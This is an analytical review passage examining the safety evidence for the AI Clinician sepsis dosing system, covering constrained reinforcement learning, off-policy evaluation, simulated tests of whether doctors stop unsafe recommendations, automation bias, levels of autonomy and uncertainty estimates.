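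OGSRL adds a "guardian", a classifier that recognises combinations of patient state and dose that are rare in the records. Another constraint limits how often the policy may enter them. The 2018 system excluded rare treatments, but the guardian also steers the policy away from treatments that would lead patients into unfamiliar states later.

These constraints are stricter than a penalty, but they apply to an average. An average limit of two unsafe hours per patient allows a policy under which 90 of 100 patients have none and the other ten have 20 each. The guarantee is also probabilistic. Yan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy meets the safety limits with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, where β and δ are error allowances. If both are 5%, the probability is at least 70%.

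They contrast their approach with shielding, in which a monitor intervenes just before an unsafe action, and argue that real-time correction is not feasible in medical treatment. This argument is unconvincing for a system that advises doctors every few hours, since software can check each recommended dose before showing it.

Their results show why limits on the patient's condition are not enough. Using a simulator learned from the records, they estimated mortality at 1.38% under the full method and 6.32% under standard care. They also trained a version that kept the limits on oxygen and urine output but had no guardian. In the simulator, this version left patients in unsafe states less often than doctors did, but its score for abrupt vasopressor changes was 50.5, compared with 4.34 for doctors. With the guardian, the score fell to 4.34. The simulated patients tolerated the unguarded version's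 dosing, which no real patient should receive. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a learned simulator can amplify bias if it is wrong, and a safety limit checked only in the simulator has the same weakness.

The guardian would be less useful against mistakes that doctors often make. Untreated low blood pressure is common in the Boston records, so a classifier that rejects unfamiliar treatment is unlikely to reject it. The limit on urine output could make one of the AI Clinician's four unsafe choices more likely, because doctors in scenario D seem to have given too much fluid to try to restore urine output. A method like OGSRL would still need separate limits on extreme doses.

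### Whether the rules make the AI unnecessary

*Rewards and reprimands* partly explains why a hospital might still need the AI even if doctors can write down which doses are unsafe. Doctors may not know the ideal dose for a patient, but they know that more fluid harms someone who already has too much. The four scenarios rule out bad doses without choosing a good one. They apply at no more than 16% of decision points, where they exclude at most nine of the 25 dose combinations. For a patient with a pressure of 50, for example, scenario A allows a litre of fluid, a moderate dose of vasopressor, or both.

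This reply shows that the rules still leave the AI doses to choose between. But an alarm based on the four scenarios would be cheap and easy to inspect, and it would address the clearest dangers. Festor and colleagues compared the AI with doctors who had no such alarm, so a hospital might get much of the reported safety advantage from the alarm alone. To be worth adding, the AI must choose better among the permitted doses, and the retraining study's only evidence that it does is a set of estimated values.

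### The values of 90 and 99.5

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of each policy by off-policy evaluation and repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The median estimate was 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. They concluded that the added safety had reduced performance only slightly.

The two AI values are based on different rewards, because only the retrained policy's reward includes the 30-point penalties. Festor and colleagues recognise that the penalties alone would lower its value. The 9.5-point gap therefore combines the penalties with any change in survival. If the penalties account for all of it, the policies are equally good at keeping patients alive. If they account for three points, the other 6.5 represent about three more deaths per 100 patients under the retrained policy. *Learning Preference-Based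 Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls direct comparisons of policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed" for this reason. Scoring both policies on survival alone and reporting unsafe choices separately would solve the problem.

The values are also implausible. On the ±100 scale, 99.5 means one death in 400 patients, and 0 means that half of the doctors' patients died. In 2018 the doctors scored 56.9, though on a different database. The retrained policy's score of 90 is hard to reconcile with the number of unsafe choices it made. If the team used the same 17,083 admissions as in 2018, 18,929 unsafe choices average 1.1 per admission, a penalty of about 33 points, so the average score would be about 67 even if every patient survived. Patients treated by the policy from the start might reach dangerous situations less often, and discounting would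 shrink the penalties, but neither obviously explains such a large gap.

A more likely explanation is that the estimates depend on the few patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy, since importance sampling gives them most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w, measures how many patients contribute substantially to an estimate. If five patients in 1,000 have a weight of 200 each and the rest have almost none, the effective sample size is about five. If those five survived, the estimate is close to +100, and nearly every resample will give the same answer. The middle half of the original policy's resampled values ran from 99.5 to 99.5, but a handful of survivors could produce this apparent precision.

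Later work has found the same weakness elsewhere. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates learned policies for stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients. It reports an effective sample size of 0.21% and rejects importance sampling for that reason. With another estimator, adding an intermediate reward made weak evidence look strong, raising the apparent gain over doctors from 0.0069 to 0.0101 and lowering the p-value from 0.048 to 0.0002.

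The choice of estimator matters for sepsis too. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) applies two methods to the same MIMIC-III data. Always giving intravenous treatment came out clearly better than never giving it under one method, but the other showed no clear difference. *Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with sepsis data, found that random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones, depending on the reward and evaluation method. An assessor should therefore ask how a random policy would have scored in the 2022 evaluation before giving any weight to the figures of 90 or 99.5.

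*EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with simulated patients, argues that agreement between importance sampling and simulation is stronger evidence than either alone. However, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that estimators can agree because they share the same assumptions. This could happen with data from dying patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, and that the records do not label these decisions. Untreated low blood pressure then looks deadlier than it is, and a policy that recommends vasopressors appears to prevent deaths that no drug could have prevented. Importance sampling and simulation both learn from those records, so both would overestimate the policy's benefit.

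## Testing whether doctors stop unsafe recommendations

Even after retraining, the AI Clinician recommended an unsafe dose at about one in 50 of the recorded decision points. A doctor would see each recommendation before a nurse acted on it, so patients' safety depends partly on how many unsafe ones doctors reject. The Imperial team tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors and simulated patients. The doctors stopped 82% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The project's 2022 technical report assumed a more generous 92% of unsafe recommendations would be stopped, and estimated that treatment would be safe in 99.8% of cases, counting a single decision for each. Over a three-day stay, the same assumptions give about a 3% chance that a patient receives at least one unsafe dose, or 6% using the 82% that doctors actually stopped.

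### A simulated ward round

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, describe the experiment. It took place in a training suite with a patient mannequin, a working bedside monitor and a paper chart, and one of the researchers played the nurse. Each doctor saw six invented patients with sepsis and followed the same steps for each:

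1. The doctor assessed the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
2. A large screen showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation.
3. The doctor said how far they agreed, gave their final doses, and could again ask for a second opinion.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

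Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The first was always safe, so that the doctors could build up some trust. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, and the study's registry entry, Veeva's *Impact and safety of AI in decision making in the ICU*, describes the adviser as a "hypothetical AI". The experiment therefore measures how doctors handle bad advice, not how often the AI Clinician gives it.

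The unsafe doses were extreme. For one patient with infected, leaking heart valves, the AI recommended a large increase in vasopressor, which would have made her damaged heart pump against a higher pressure. For two others who depended on the vasopressor, it recommended stopping or nearly stopping it. The York team had identified this kind of sudden drop as a hazard, but the four scenarios of 2022 do not cover it.

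The doctors decided on a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation, as in York's workflow. A hospital that shows the recommendation first cannot assume that its doctors would stop as many unsafe recommendations.

### Three figures for the same experiment

Each of the 38 doctors saw two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 76. The technical report gives the share they stopped as 81.6% (62 of 76), while the 2025 article gives 83%. The article also gives separate percentages for junior doctors (those with less than five years in intensive care) and senior doctors, from which the counts can be reconstructed. These percentages fit a total of 62, so the 83% looks like a mistake.

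| Response to unsafe advice | Junior doctors (17) | Senior doctors (21) | All (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 27 of 34 (79%) | 35 of 42 (83%) | 62 of 76 (82%) |
| Did not stop it, but asked for a second opinion | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Did neither | 2 (6%) | 4 (10%) | 6 (8%) |

The 92% in the article's abstract includes the eight requests for a second opinion as well as the 62 stops. The abstract gives this figure alongside the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors rejected, but the 29% includes only stops. Doctors asked for a second opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so a comparable figure would be at least 36%.

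Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely reject the unsafe advice. This is plausible, but a doctor may ask for help without having noticed the danger. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. A senior colleague may also be hard to reach at night, or may miss the error. The senior doctors in the experiment stopped five out of six unsafe recommendations. If the colleagues consulted did equally well, one or two of the eight would still have got through.

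The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped also matters, because a doctor who rejected everything would stop all unsafe advice. Of 1,000 recommendations from the retrained AI Clinician, about 19 would be unsafe. At the simulation's rates, doctors would stop 16 of those and 284 of the safe ones, so about 95% of their stops would concern safe advice. Doctors might then trust the system more and stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe. Or they might give up on the system, which would be safe but would remove any benefit from it.

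Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The team measured influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose),

which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it. Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, the AI recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The influence is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. Unsafe advice did not have significantly less influence than safe advice on this scale, and because it was further from what doctors intended, the same fraction meant a bigger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors who shifted most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is reassuring. But an assessor should look at the doses that doctors finally ordered as well as the number of stops.

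In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe advice they had decided to stop. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The York analysis counted nurses who question an order among the existing safeguards, but this result shows that a colleague who trusts the AI can also persuade a doctor to accept unsafe advice.

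### What the doctors looked at

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for only 19 of them. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

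Doctors also did not look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after seeing unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised a bad dose mainly by comparing it with the one they already had in mind. If so, having doctors choose a dose first may protect patients better than explaining the AI's choice, although the experiment had no group that saw the advice first.

The explanations were unlikely to help doctors spot unsafe recommendations, because the researchers used the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. They included the model's most influential inputs and its predicted change in mortality, but nothing that indicated a particular dose was dangerous. A study that varied the quality of the explanations might find that good ones help doctors spot bad advice. This study shows that asking doctors whether explanations are useful is a poor way to find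 out. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated a given type highly did not look at it more.

### From a miss rate to a risk per patient

The technical report treats the doctor as a safety barrier and multiplies three rates:

0.16 × 0.12 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0015.

The 16% is the share of decision points in the Boston records that met the conditions of one of the four unsafe scenarios. The 12% is the share of those points at which the retrained policy chose the unsafe dose (18,929 out of about 158,000). This is different from the retrained policy's 12% advantage over doctors. The 8% is the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors in the simulation neither stopped nor referred to a colleague. Multiplying the three percentages gives an unsafe dose at about 0.15% of decisions, which is where the 99.8% comes from.

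A patient does not face just one decision. The AI Clinician's four-hour steps make 18 decisions in 72 hours. If p is the risk at each one and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe dose is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁸.

| What counts as catching the error | Miss rate | Risk per decision | Risk per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and all requests for a second opinion | 8% | 0.15% | 2.7% |
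| Stops, and second opinions that catch five errors in six | 9.6% | 0.19% | 3.3% |
| Stops alone | 18.4% | 0.35% | 6.2% |
| Nothing, because no doctor checks the advice | 100% | 1.9% | 29% |

Doctors clearly help, reducing the risk from 29% to between 3% and 6%. But a hospital that treats 1,000 such patients a year should still expect 27 to 62 of them to receive at least one dose that the project's own experts called unsafe, which sounds very different from 99.8% safe. The 18.4% miss rate is also based on only 76 trials, giving it a margin of error of about nine percentage points in each direction, so the 6% figure could be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

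Independence is the easiest assumption to challenge. A patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low at noon may well be in the same state at four o'clock, with the same doctor on duty and the same advice on the screen. Errors would then cluster in fewer patients. The expected number of unsafe doses would stay the same, about 64 per 1,000 patients if only stops count. If each affected patient received four of them, 16 patients would be affected instead of 62, but each would be in much greater danger. The risk per patient also depends on the number of decisions. The doctors in the simulation set doses for one hour, and a system that gave advice hourly would make 72 recommendations in three days. The formula then gives a 22% risk per patient for stops alone, though errors an hour apart are even less likely to be independent.

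### Why the miss rate may not carry over

The doctors saw unsafe advice in one case out of three, while the retrained policy would produce it in about one of every 50 recommendations. People tend to miss a larger share of events when those events are rare. The doctors also had no other patients to care for and no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively. Doctors on a night shift, using a product their hospital had approved, would probably be less suspicious. But the simulation made the task harder in a few ways, because the doctors in the study could not watch a patient respond over several hours or consult most of their usual colleagues.

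Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. Milder errors are harder to notice, and the calculation omits them and every other hazard outside the four scenarios.

The 8% miss rate is least believable for the AI Clinician's most common unsafe choice, leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated (at least 11,765 of the 18,929). Doctors often do the same, and a doctor who already planned to give nothing has no reason to stop the recommendation. If doctors let half of these recommendations through, the risk from these alone would be 0.6% per decision, or about 10% per patient. Doctors probably had good reasons for waiting in many cases, so some of those patients would have come to no harm. But in those cases the AI's advice was not unsafe either, and the 12% is too high. The calculation bases its hazard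 rate on one definition of "unsafe" but its miss rate on six cases that doctors had found easy to agree on.

The technical report's conclusion also needs the doctor's own dose to be safe once the AI has been overruled. In the Boston records, doctors chose the unsafe dose at about 14% of the points at risk, slightly more often than the retrained AI. They also overruled 29% of safe advice in the simulation. If both rates held in practice and were unrelated, doctors would replace a safe recommendation with an unsafe dose at

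0.16 × 0.88 × 0.29 × 0.14 ≈ 0.6%

of decisions, which is more than the 0.35% from missed errors. Doctors would make these mistakes without the AI too, so they are no argument against using it. They do contradict the claim that 99.8% of cases would receive safe treatment. What the calculation estimates is how often unsafe advice from the AI would reach the patient unchallenged.

### Following half of the advice

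A doctor does not have to accept or reject a recommendation as a whole. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians real patient cases and recommendations from the AI Clinician itself, and asked them to think aloud. They found four patterns of behaviour:

- **Ignore:** the AI affects none of the clinician's decisions.
- **Consider:** the clinician either defers to the recommendation or overrides it.
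- **Rely:** the clinician accepts some part of the recommendation every time.
- **Negotiate:** the clinician weighs the parts separately, and follows some while changing or delaying others.

Negotiating over a recommendation will often be good clinical judgement, but it can be dangerous because the AI Clinician recommends fluid and vasopressor as a pair, and one dose may be safe only with the other. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 50 and the AI recommends no fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor. The doctor agrees to give no fluid but decides to wait an hour before starting the vasopressor. The patient now receives neither, which is unsafe under scenario A, even though the AI's recommendation was safe. Checking the recommendation against the four scenarios would not reveal this problem, and neither would the stop question in the simulation. An assessor would have to apply the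 scenarios to the doctors' final doses.

Explanations made these clinicians more confident in the AI but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it. This fits the eye-tracking result. It also suggests that doctors who become more confident without better reason may be less likely to ask for a second opinion, the response that raised the simulation's figure from 82% to 92%.

A much larger experiment had more favourable results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions. Those who saw a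 simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a definite but doubtful recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the case.

This is good evidence that doctors can filter poor advice on sepsis even when the errors are less obvious than in the Imperial study. But almost 44% of decisions in the best group were still not optimal. The 31.8% figure is for following the advice blindly, so the gap does not show that doctors did better with the advice than they would have done without it.

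### Automation bias in other experiments

Automation bias appears stronger in some studies outside sepsis. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes how Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested nurses with an AI that was sometimes misleading. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who reviewed ten past patient cases, according to Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025), whose title gives the main result. Because 97% of the participants were students, the result is weak evidence about consultants, but it is more relevant to the nurses and junior doctors who staff a unit at night.

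*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, criticises safety evaluations that assess the AI and the people who use it separately. The technical report's barrier calculation does this by multiplying the AI's error rate in Boston records by doctors' miss rate in invented cases. The product is too low if doctors tend to miss the same errors that the AI tends to make, and the figures for untreated low blood pressure suggest that they do.

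Experience seems to protect doctors from wrong AI advice in diagnosis. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians stayed as accurate when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. In the Imperial simulation, junior and senior doctors differed only slightly in how often they stopped unsafe advice, but with 76 trials the study could easily have missed a larger difference.

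But experience did not protect the 223 physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study by three psychologists at Spanish universities (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

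| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Patients treated, "high" / "low" label | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average rating given, "high" / "low" label | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

In both experiments the physicians followed the labels and still believed them after seeing the results. In the second they also concluded that a useless drug worked. Their own treatment choices limited the evidence they saw. For example, a physician in the first experiment who treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients left only about three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow it significantly more, so a survey of attitudes would not have identified those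 most likely to follow it.

Vinas and colleagues recognise that trusting the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no information about the patients beyond the label. This lack of information probably explains much of the difference from the Imperial result. A doctor who knows that stopping norepinephrine suddenly is dangerous can reject that advice. But nobody knows the correct fluid dose for a particular patient, so when the AI recommends somewhat too much, the doctor is closer to the position of the physicians in the Spanish study.

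Once a hospital starts using a system like the AI Clinician, doctors are unlikely to notice from experience alone that its advice is harming a particular group of patients. The physicians in the Spanish study got a clear answer after every decision and still failed to discover that the labels were wrong. In sepsis, feedback is less clear because the outcome may take weeks and depends on dozens of other treatments.

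## Choosing a level of autonomy and signalling uncertainty

Doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped about four in five unsafe recommendations, so the harm a dosing system can do depends partly on how closely doctors check its recommendations. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels of autonomy, from no AI to an AI with no human backup. The AI Clinician belongs at level 1, because doctors see its advice and set the dose themselves. At level 3 it would set doses alone and alert a doctor when its uncertainty was high, which requires a reliable way to measure that uncertainty. The Imperial team built a prototype of such a measure in 2021 but did not test whether it would catch a dangerous dose.

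### From advice to full control

Festor and colleagues describe in general terms what each level requires. The last column lists the corresponding evidence an assessor would need for sepsis dosing.

| Level | Dosing example | Who sets the dose | Who is responsible | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard care, no AI | Doctor | Human | Outcomes and unsafe doses under ordinary care, as a baseline |
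| 1 | Doctors can see the AI's recommendation | Doctor | Human | Doctors reject bad advice, and can treat patients without the system |
| 2 | The AI changes doses while doctors check continually | AI, unless a doctor takes over | Human | The doctor on watch notices a bad dose and corrects it in time |
| 3 | The AI changes doses and alerts a doctor when it is very uncertain | AI, with a doctor available | AI | The system recognises when it may be wrong, and help arrives in time |
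| 4 | The AI changes doses with no human backup | AI | AI | Safe doses in every situation within the stated use |

In the simulation, unsafe advice changed doctors' doses even when they rejected it, so requiring little of a level 1 sepsis adviser is too lenient. The argument for doing so is that a fault should have minimal impact if doctors are free to ignore the advice, just as a driver who distrusts satellite navigation can follow the road signs. Doctors have no equivalent of road signs to show them the correct amount of fluid.

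The simulation's final question was whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to give the dose. A level 2 supervisor has to make the same decision, but would have to notice the problem unprompted, perhaps at the end of a night shift, whereas the doctors in the study were looking at one patient and had been asked for a verdict.

Some hospital equipment already works at the higher levels. Festor and colleagues place experimental anaesthetic pumps at level 2 and ventilators that gradually reduce their own support at level 3. They consider level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing at present and doubt that it would ever be desirable. They also point out that the level is a poor guide to risk unless one knows the task, since a fully autonomous lawnmower can do less damage than a car that only keeps its lane.

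Festor and colleagues cite an earlier scale by Bitterman and colleagues (2020). *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement from the Harvard group behind that scale, presents it as a risk-based model to guide regulation and clinical evaluation. Levels on both scales depend on who monitors the patient and who is available as backup, but those on the Harvard scale also depend on how narrow the intended use is. Its top level is a system that works alone in any medical setting, whereas Festor's level 4 covers only the system's defined scope. Extending a sepsis system from one hospital's patients to all patients would therefore matter on the Harvard scale even if the doctor's role stayed the same.

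The two scales differ most over who is responsible for an error at level 3. Festor and colleagues assign responsibility to the AI, while the Harvard group would ask whether the AI caused the error directly or the doctor made it after being called in. The Harvard group's rule is more useful because a program cannot pay damages or explain itself to a family. A hospital that wrote "AI" in the responsibility column of its safety case would still have to name a person or an organisation.

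### Why a dosing policy is harder to test than a scan reader

American regulators have approved programs that look for strokes in brain scans and alert a doctor. These programs are built with supervised learning, which means they learn from labelled examples, and they can be tested on labelled examples too. An assessor can run one on 1,000 old scans that specialists have already diagnosed and count the strokes it misses. The program's output does not affect the scans.

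Specialists cannot mark the AI Clinician's recommendations in this way, because they disagree about the best dose, and engineers cannot safely let it experiment on patients. The records show only what happened after the doctor's dose, and that outcome is hard to attribute to the dose because doctors make dozens of other decisions before the patient recovers or dies, each in response to the patient's condition. Doctors also give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so large doses are associated with high mortality even when they help.

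Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how little evidence patient records can provide for judging a learned policy. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained and evaluated sepsis policies on the same Boston database. In a test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had received the learned policy's treatment at every step. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

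They also examined the usual graph of mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given, which had seemed to support both versions of the York model. The graph had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

The recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices in the programming. When Gottesman's team grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A hospital would not accept a tool whose advice changed that much after it was retrained on the same data. The AI Clinician uses 750 states, so its agreement rate could be different, and an assessor should ask for it.

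The level of autonomy and the difficulty of testing are therefore separate matters. An anaesthetic pump at level 2 has more control than the AI Clinician, but a doctor tells it what drug concentration to reach and engineers can measure whether it does. Nobody gives the AI Clinician a target of that kind. (Supervised learning is not always easy to test either. A program that predicts which patients will deteriorate has to learn from records in which treatment prevented some of the deterioration.)

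### A dose that six patients received

A policy that picks the dose with the best average result can choose wrongly when few patients received that dose. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for recommendations much more aggressive than doctors' usual practice. In one patient state, which appeared 632 times in the training records, most measurements were normal. Doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor.

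Doctors had made their usual choice 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived, or 92%. They had chosen the policy's treatment six times, and all six patients survived. On average the rare treatment looks better. But if it made no difference at all, and each patient had a 92% chance of living, six out of six would survive

0.92⁶ ≈ 0.6,

or about 60% of the time. Even a treatment that only 61% of patients survived would produce six survivors in six about one time in 20. The AI Clinician's calculation takes no account of how many patients lie behind an average. With 25 possible doses in each state, several may rest on a handful of patients, and the dose with the luckiest handful tends to win.

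Ji's team read the notes of one patient in this state, a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors had almost stopped both treatments. The policy would have restarted them, but she went home in good condition without either.

The same thing happened in many other states. In the 100 states where doctors had chosen the policy's treatment least often, they had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for their usual treatment. Their usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, and in 49 of those 87 the dose was in the upper half of all non-zero doses. Patients were often in these states, which make up 13% of the 750 states and 26% of the recorded steps. The danger is usually an unfamiliar dose for a familiar kind of patient, so a warning that appeared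 only for unfamiliar patients would miss it.

The 2018 rule against rare treatments, which Komorowski and colleagues cited in 2019 as a safety feature, still allows a treatment with six examples, because its cut-off is five. Ji's team found 15 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time.

The way the developers cut off the records may add to the problem. They recorded patients still in intensive care at the twentieth step as finishing there, with their eventual survival or death as the outcome. A patient still on a high dose of a vasopressor could thus appear to go straight from the drug to recovery, although doctors would normally wean the patient off it first. In the training records, 4.9% of the stays that ended in discharge and survival ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% in the stays that Ji's team simulated with the model.

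For the sickest patients, the bias towards rare treatments works in the opposite direction. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients receive intensive treatment and many die, so the well-documented options all have poor average outcomes, and an option with almost no data can appear better. The researchers advise keeping to treatments with enough examples and to policies fairly close to what doctors do.

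Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had raised a related concern about the treatment suggested for individual patients, objecting that the AI Clinician would give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the patient in the critics' example had been assessed by a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and that one patient's chart is weak evidence. They also defended the strategy itself, noting that most recommended vasopressor doses were below 0.22 µg/kg/min and that a randomised trial had found that early norepinephrine improved the control of shock.

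The reply about the different model was a fair response to Jeter's example, but it does not apply to Ji's results, which came from the developers' own code. The defence of early, low doses also does not cover the 49 larger ones. Komorowski and colleagues did accept that their first model might have learned some incorrect decisions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

In a separate paper from 2021, Festor and colleagues proposed that the system should report how far to trust each recommendation. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty:

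- **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from chance in the world. Two patients with the same measurements can respond differently to the same dose, and more records would not change that.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from limited knowledge. It is high when the system has learned from few similar cases, and more records would reduce it.

One proposal is that doctors should watch the patient closely when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and give the recommendation little weight when epistemic uncertainty is high.

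The method comes from Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Instead of one Q-value for each dose, their networks estimate a range of possible returns, described by quantiles. If the 10% quantile is −40, for example, one patient in ten should do worse than −40. They also consider many networks that fit the data about equally well. Writing yᵢ(θ) for the i-th quantile according to a network with weights θ, the two uncertainties are

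epistemic variance = average over i of [variance over θ of yᵢ(θ)]

aleatoric variance = variance over i of [average over θ of yᵢ(θ)].

Epistemic variance measures how much the networks disagree, and aleatoric variance measures how widely outcomes vary once that disagreement is averaged out. They add up to the total variance. Two networks are enough to estimate both. Half the average squared difference between the two networks' quantiles estimates the epistemic variance, and the covariance of those quantiles estimates the aleatoric variance.

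The invented example below uses the ±100 scale and three quantiles per network. The uncertainties are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.

| Dose | Network A | Network B | Average return | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20, 60, 100 | 24, 60, 96 | 60 | 2 | 31 |
| Rare | 90, 95, 100 | 30, 35, 40 | 65 | 42 | 4 |

An ordinary policy picks the rare dose because its estimated value is higher (65 versus 60). The epistemic column shows that this preference is weak, since one network estimates that the dose is excellent and the other that it is mediocre.

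It might seem that building these numbers into the choice of dose would fix the problem, but the rule that Clements and colleagues used does not. It gives each action the score

average return − λ × aleatoric uncertainty,

where λ sets how strongly to avoid risk. With λ = 0.5, a value they used in one experiment, the common dose scores about 44 and the rare dose 63, so the rare dose wins by more than before. The rule then adds random variation to each score in proportion to the epistemic uncertainty. This makes the program try poorly known actions from time to time and learn from the results, which is sensible in a video game and unacceptable on a ward.

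A cautious rule for patients would also subtract the epistemic uncertainty. In the example, subtracting half of this uncertainty and nothing else gives 59 for the common dose and 44 for the rare one. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) came closer to this for sepsis in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*. Their system scores each treatment on its expected value, the model's uncertainty and how often doctors would choose it. It also offers nine treatments instead of 25, so that each has more examples.

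### What the sepsis test showed

Festor and colleagues first tried the method on two small grids in which a program has to find its way to a goal, and it produced the results it should on both. In one grid, they left out of the training data 99% of the moves made from the central square, and epistemic uncertainty was high there. The other grid had a cliff and a wind that pushed the program over the edge 20% of the time. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could still do the most damage.

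They then applied it to the AI Clinician and obtained both kinds of uncertainty for every combination of state and action. As expected, epistemic uncertainty was high only in the rarer states. The paper ends with a sketch of a screen that shows a confidence score and the likely variation in outcome beside the recommended dose.

In this design the doctor chooses the dose, and Festor and colleagues report no sepsis recommendation that changed because of the uncertainty. They also did not check whether doses with high epistemic uncertainty were more often unsafe. Their published comparison is between states, whereas Ji's results suggest that the most misleading recommendations occur in common states. The method could probably flag those recommendations too, because it gives a value for each dose, but this needs a separate test, such as whether it flags the treatment that six patients received.

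Such a test would also clear up whether the frequency of each state comes from the hospital records or from simulated runs of the learned policy, since Festor and colleagues describe it both ways. If the program trained on simulated patients, the treatment given to six real patients could have appeared thousands of times in its training data. Its networks' outputs might then agree closely, even though the evidence still came from six people.

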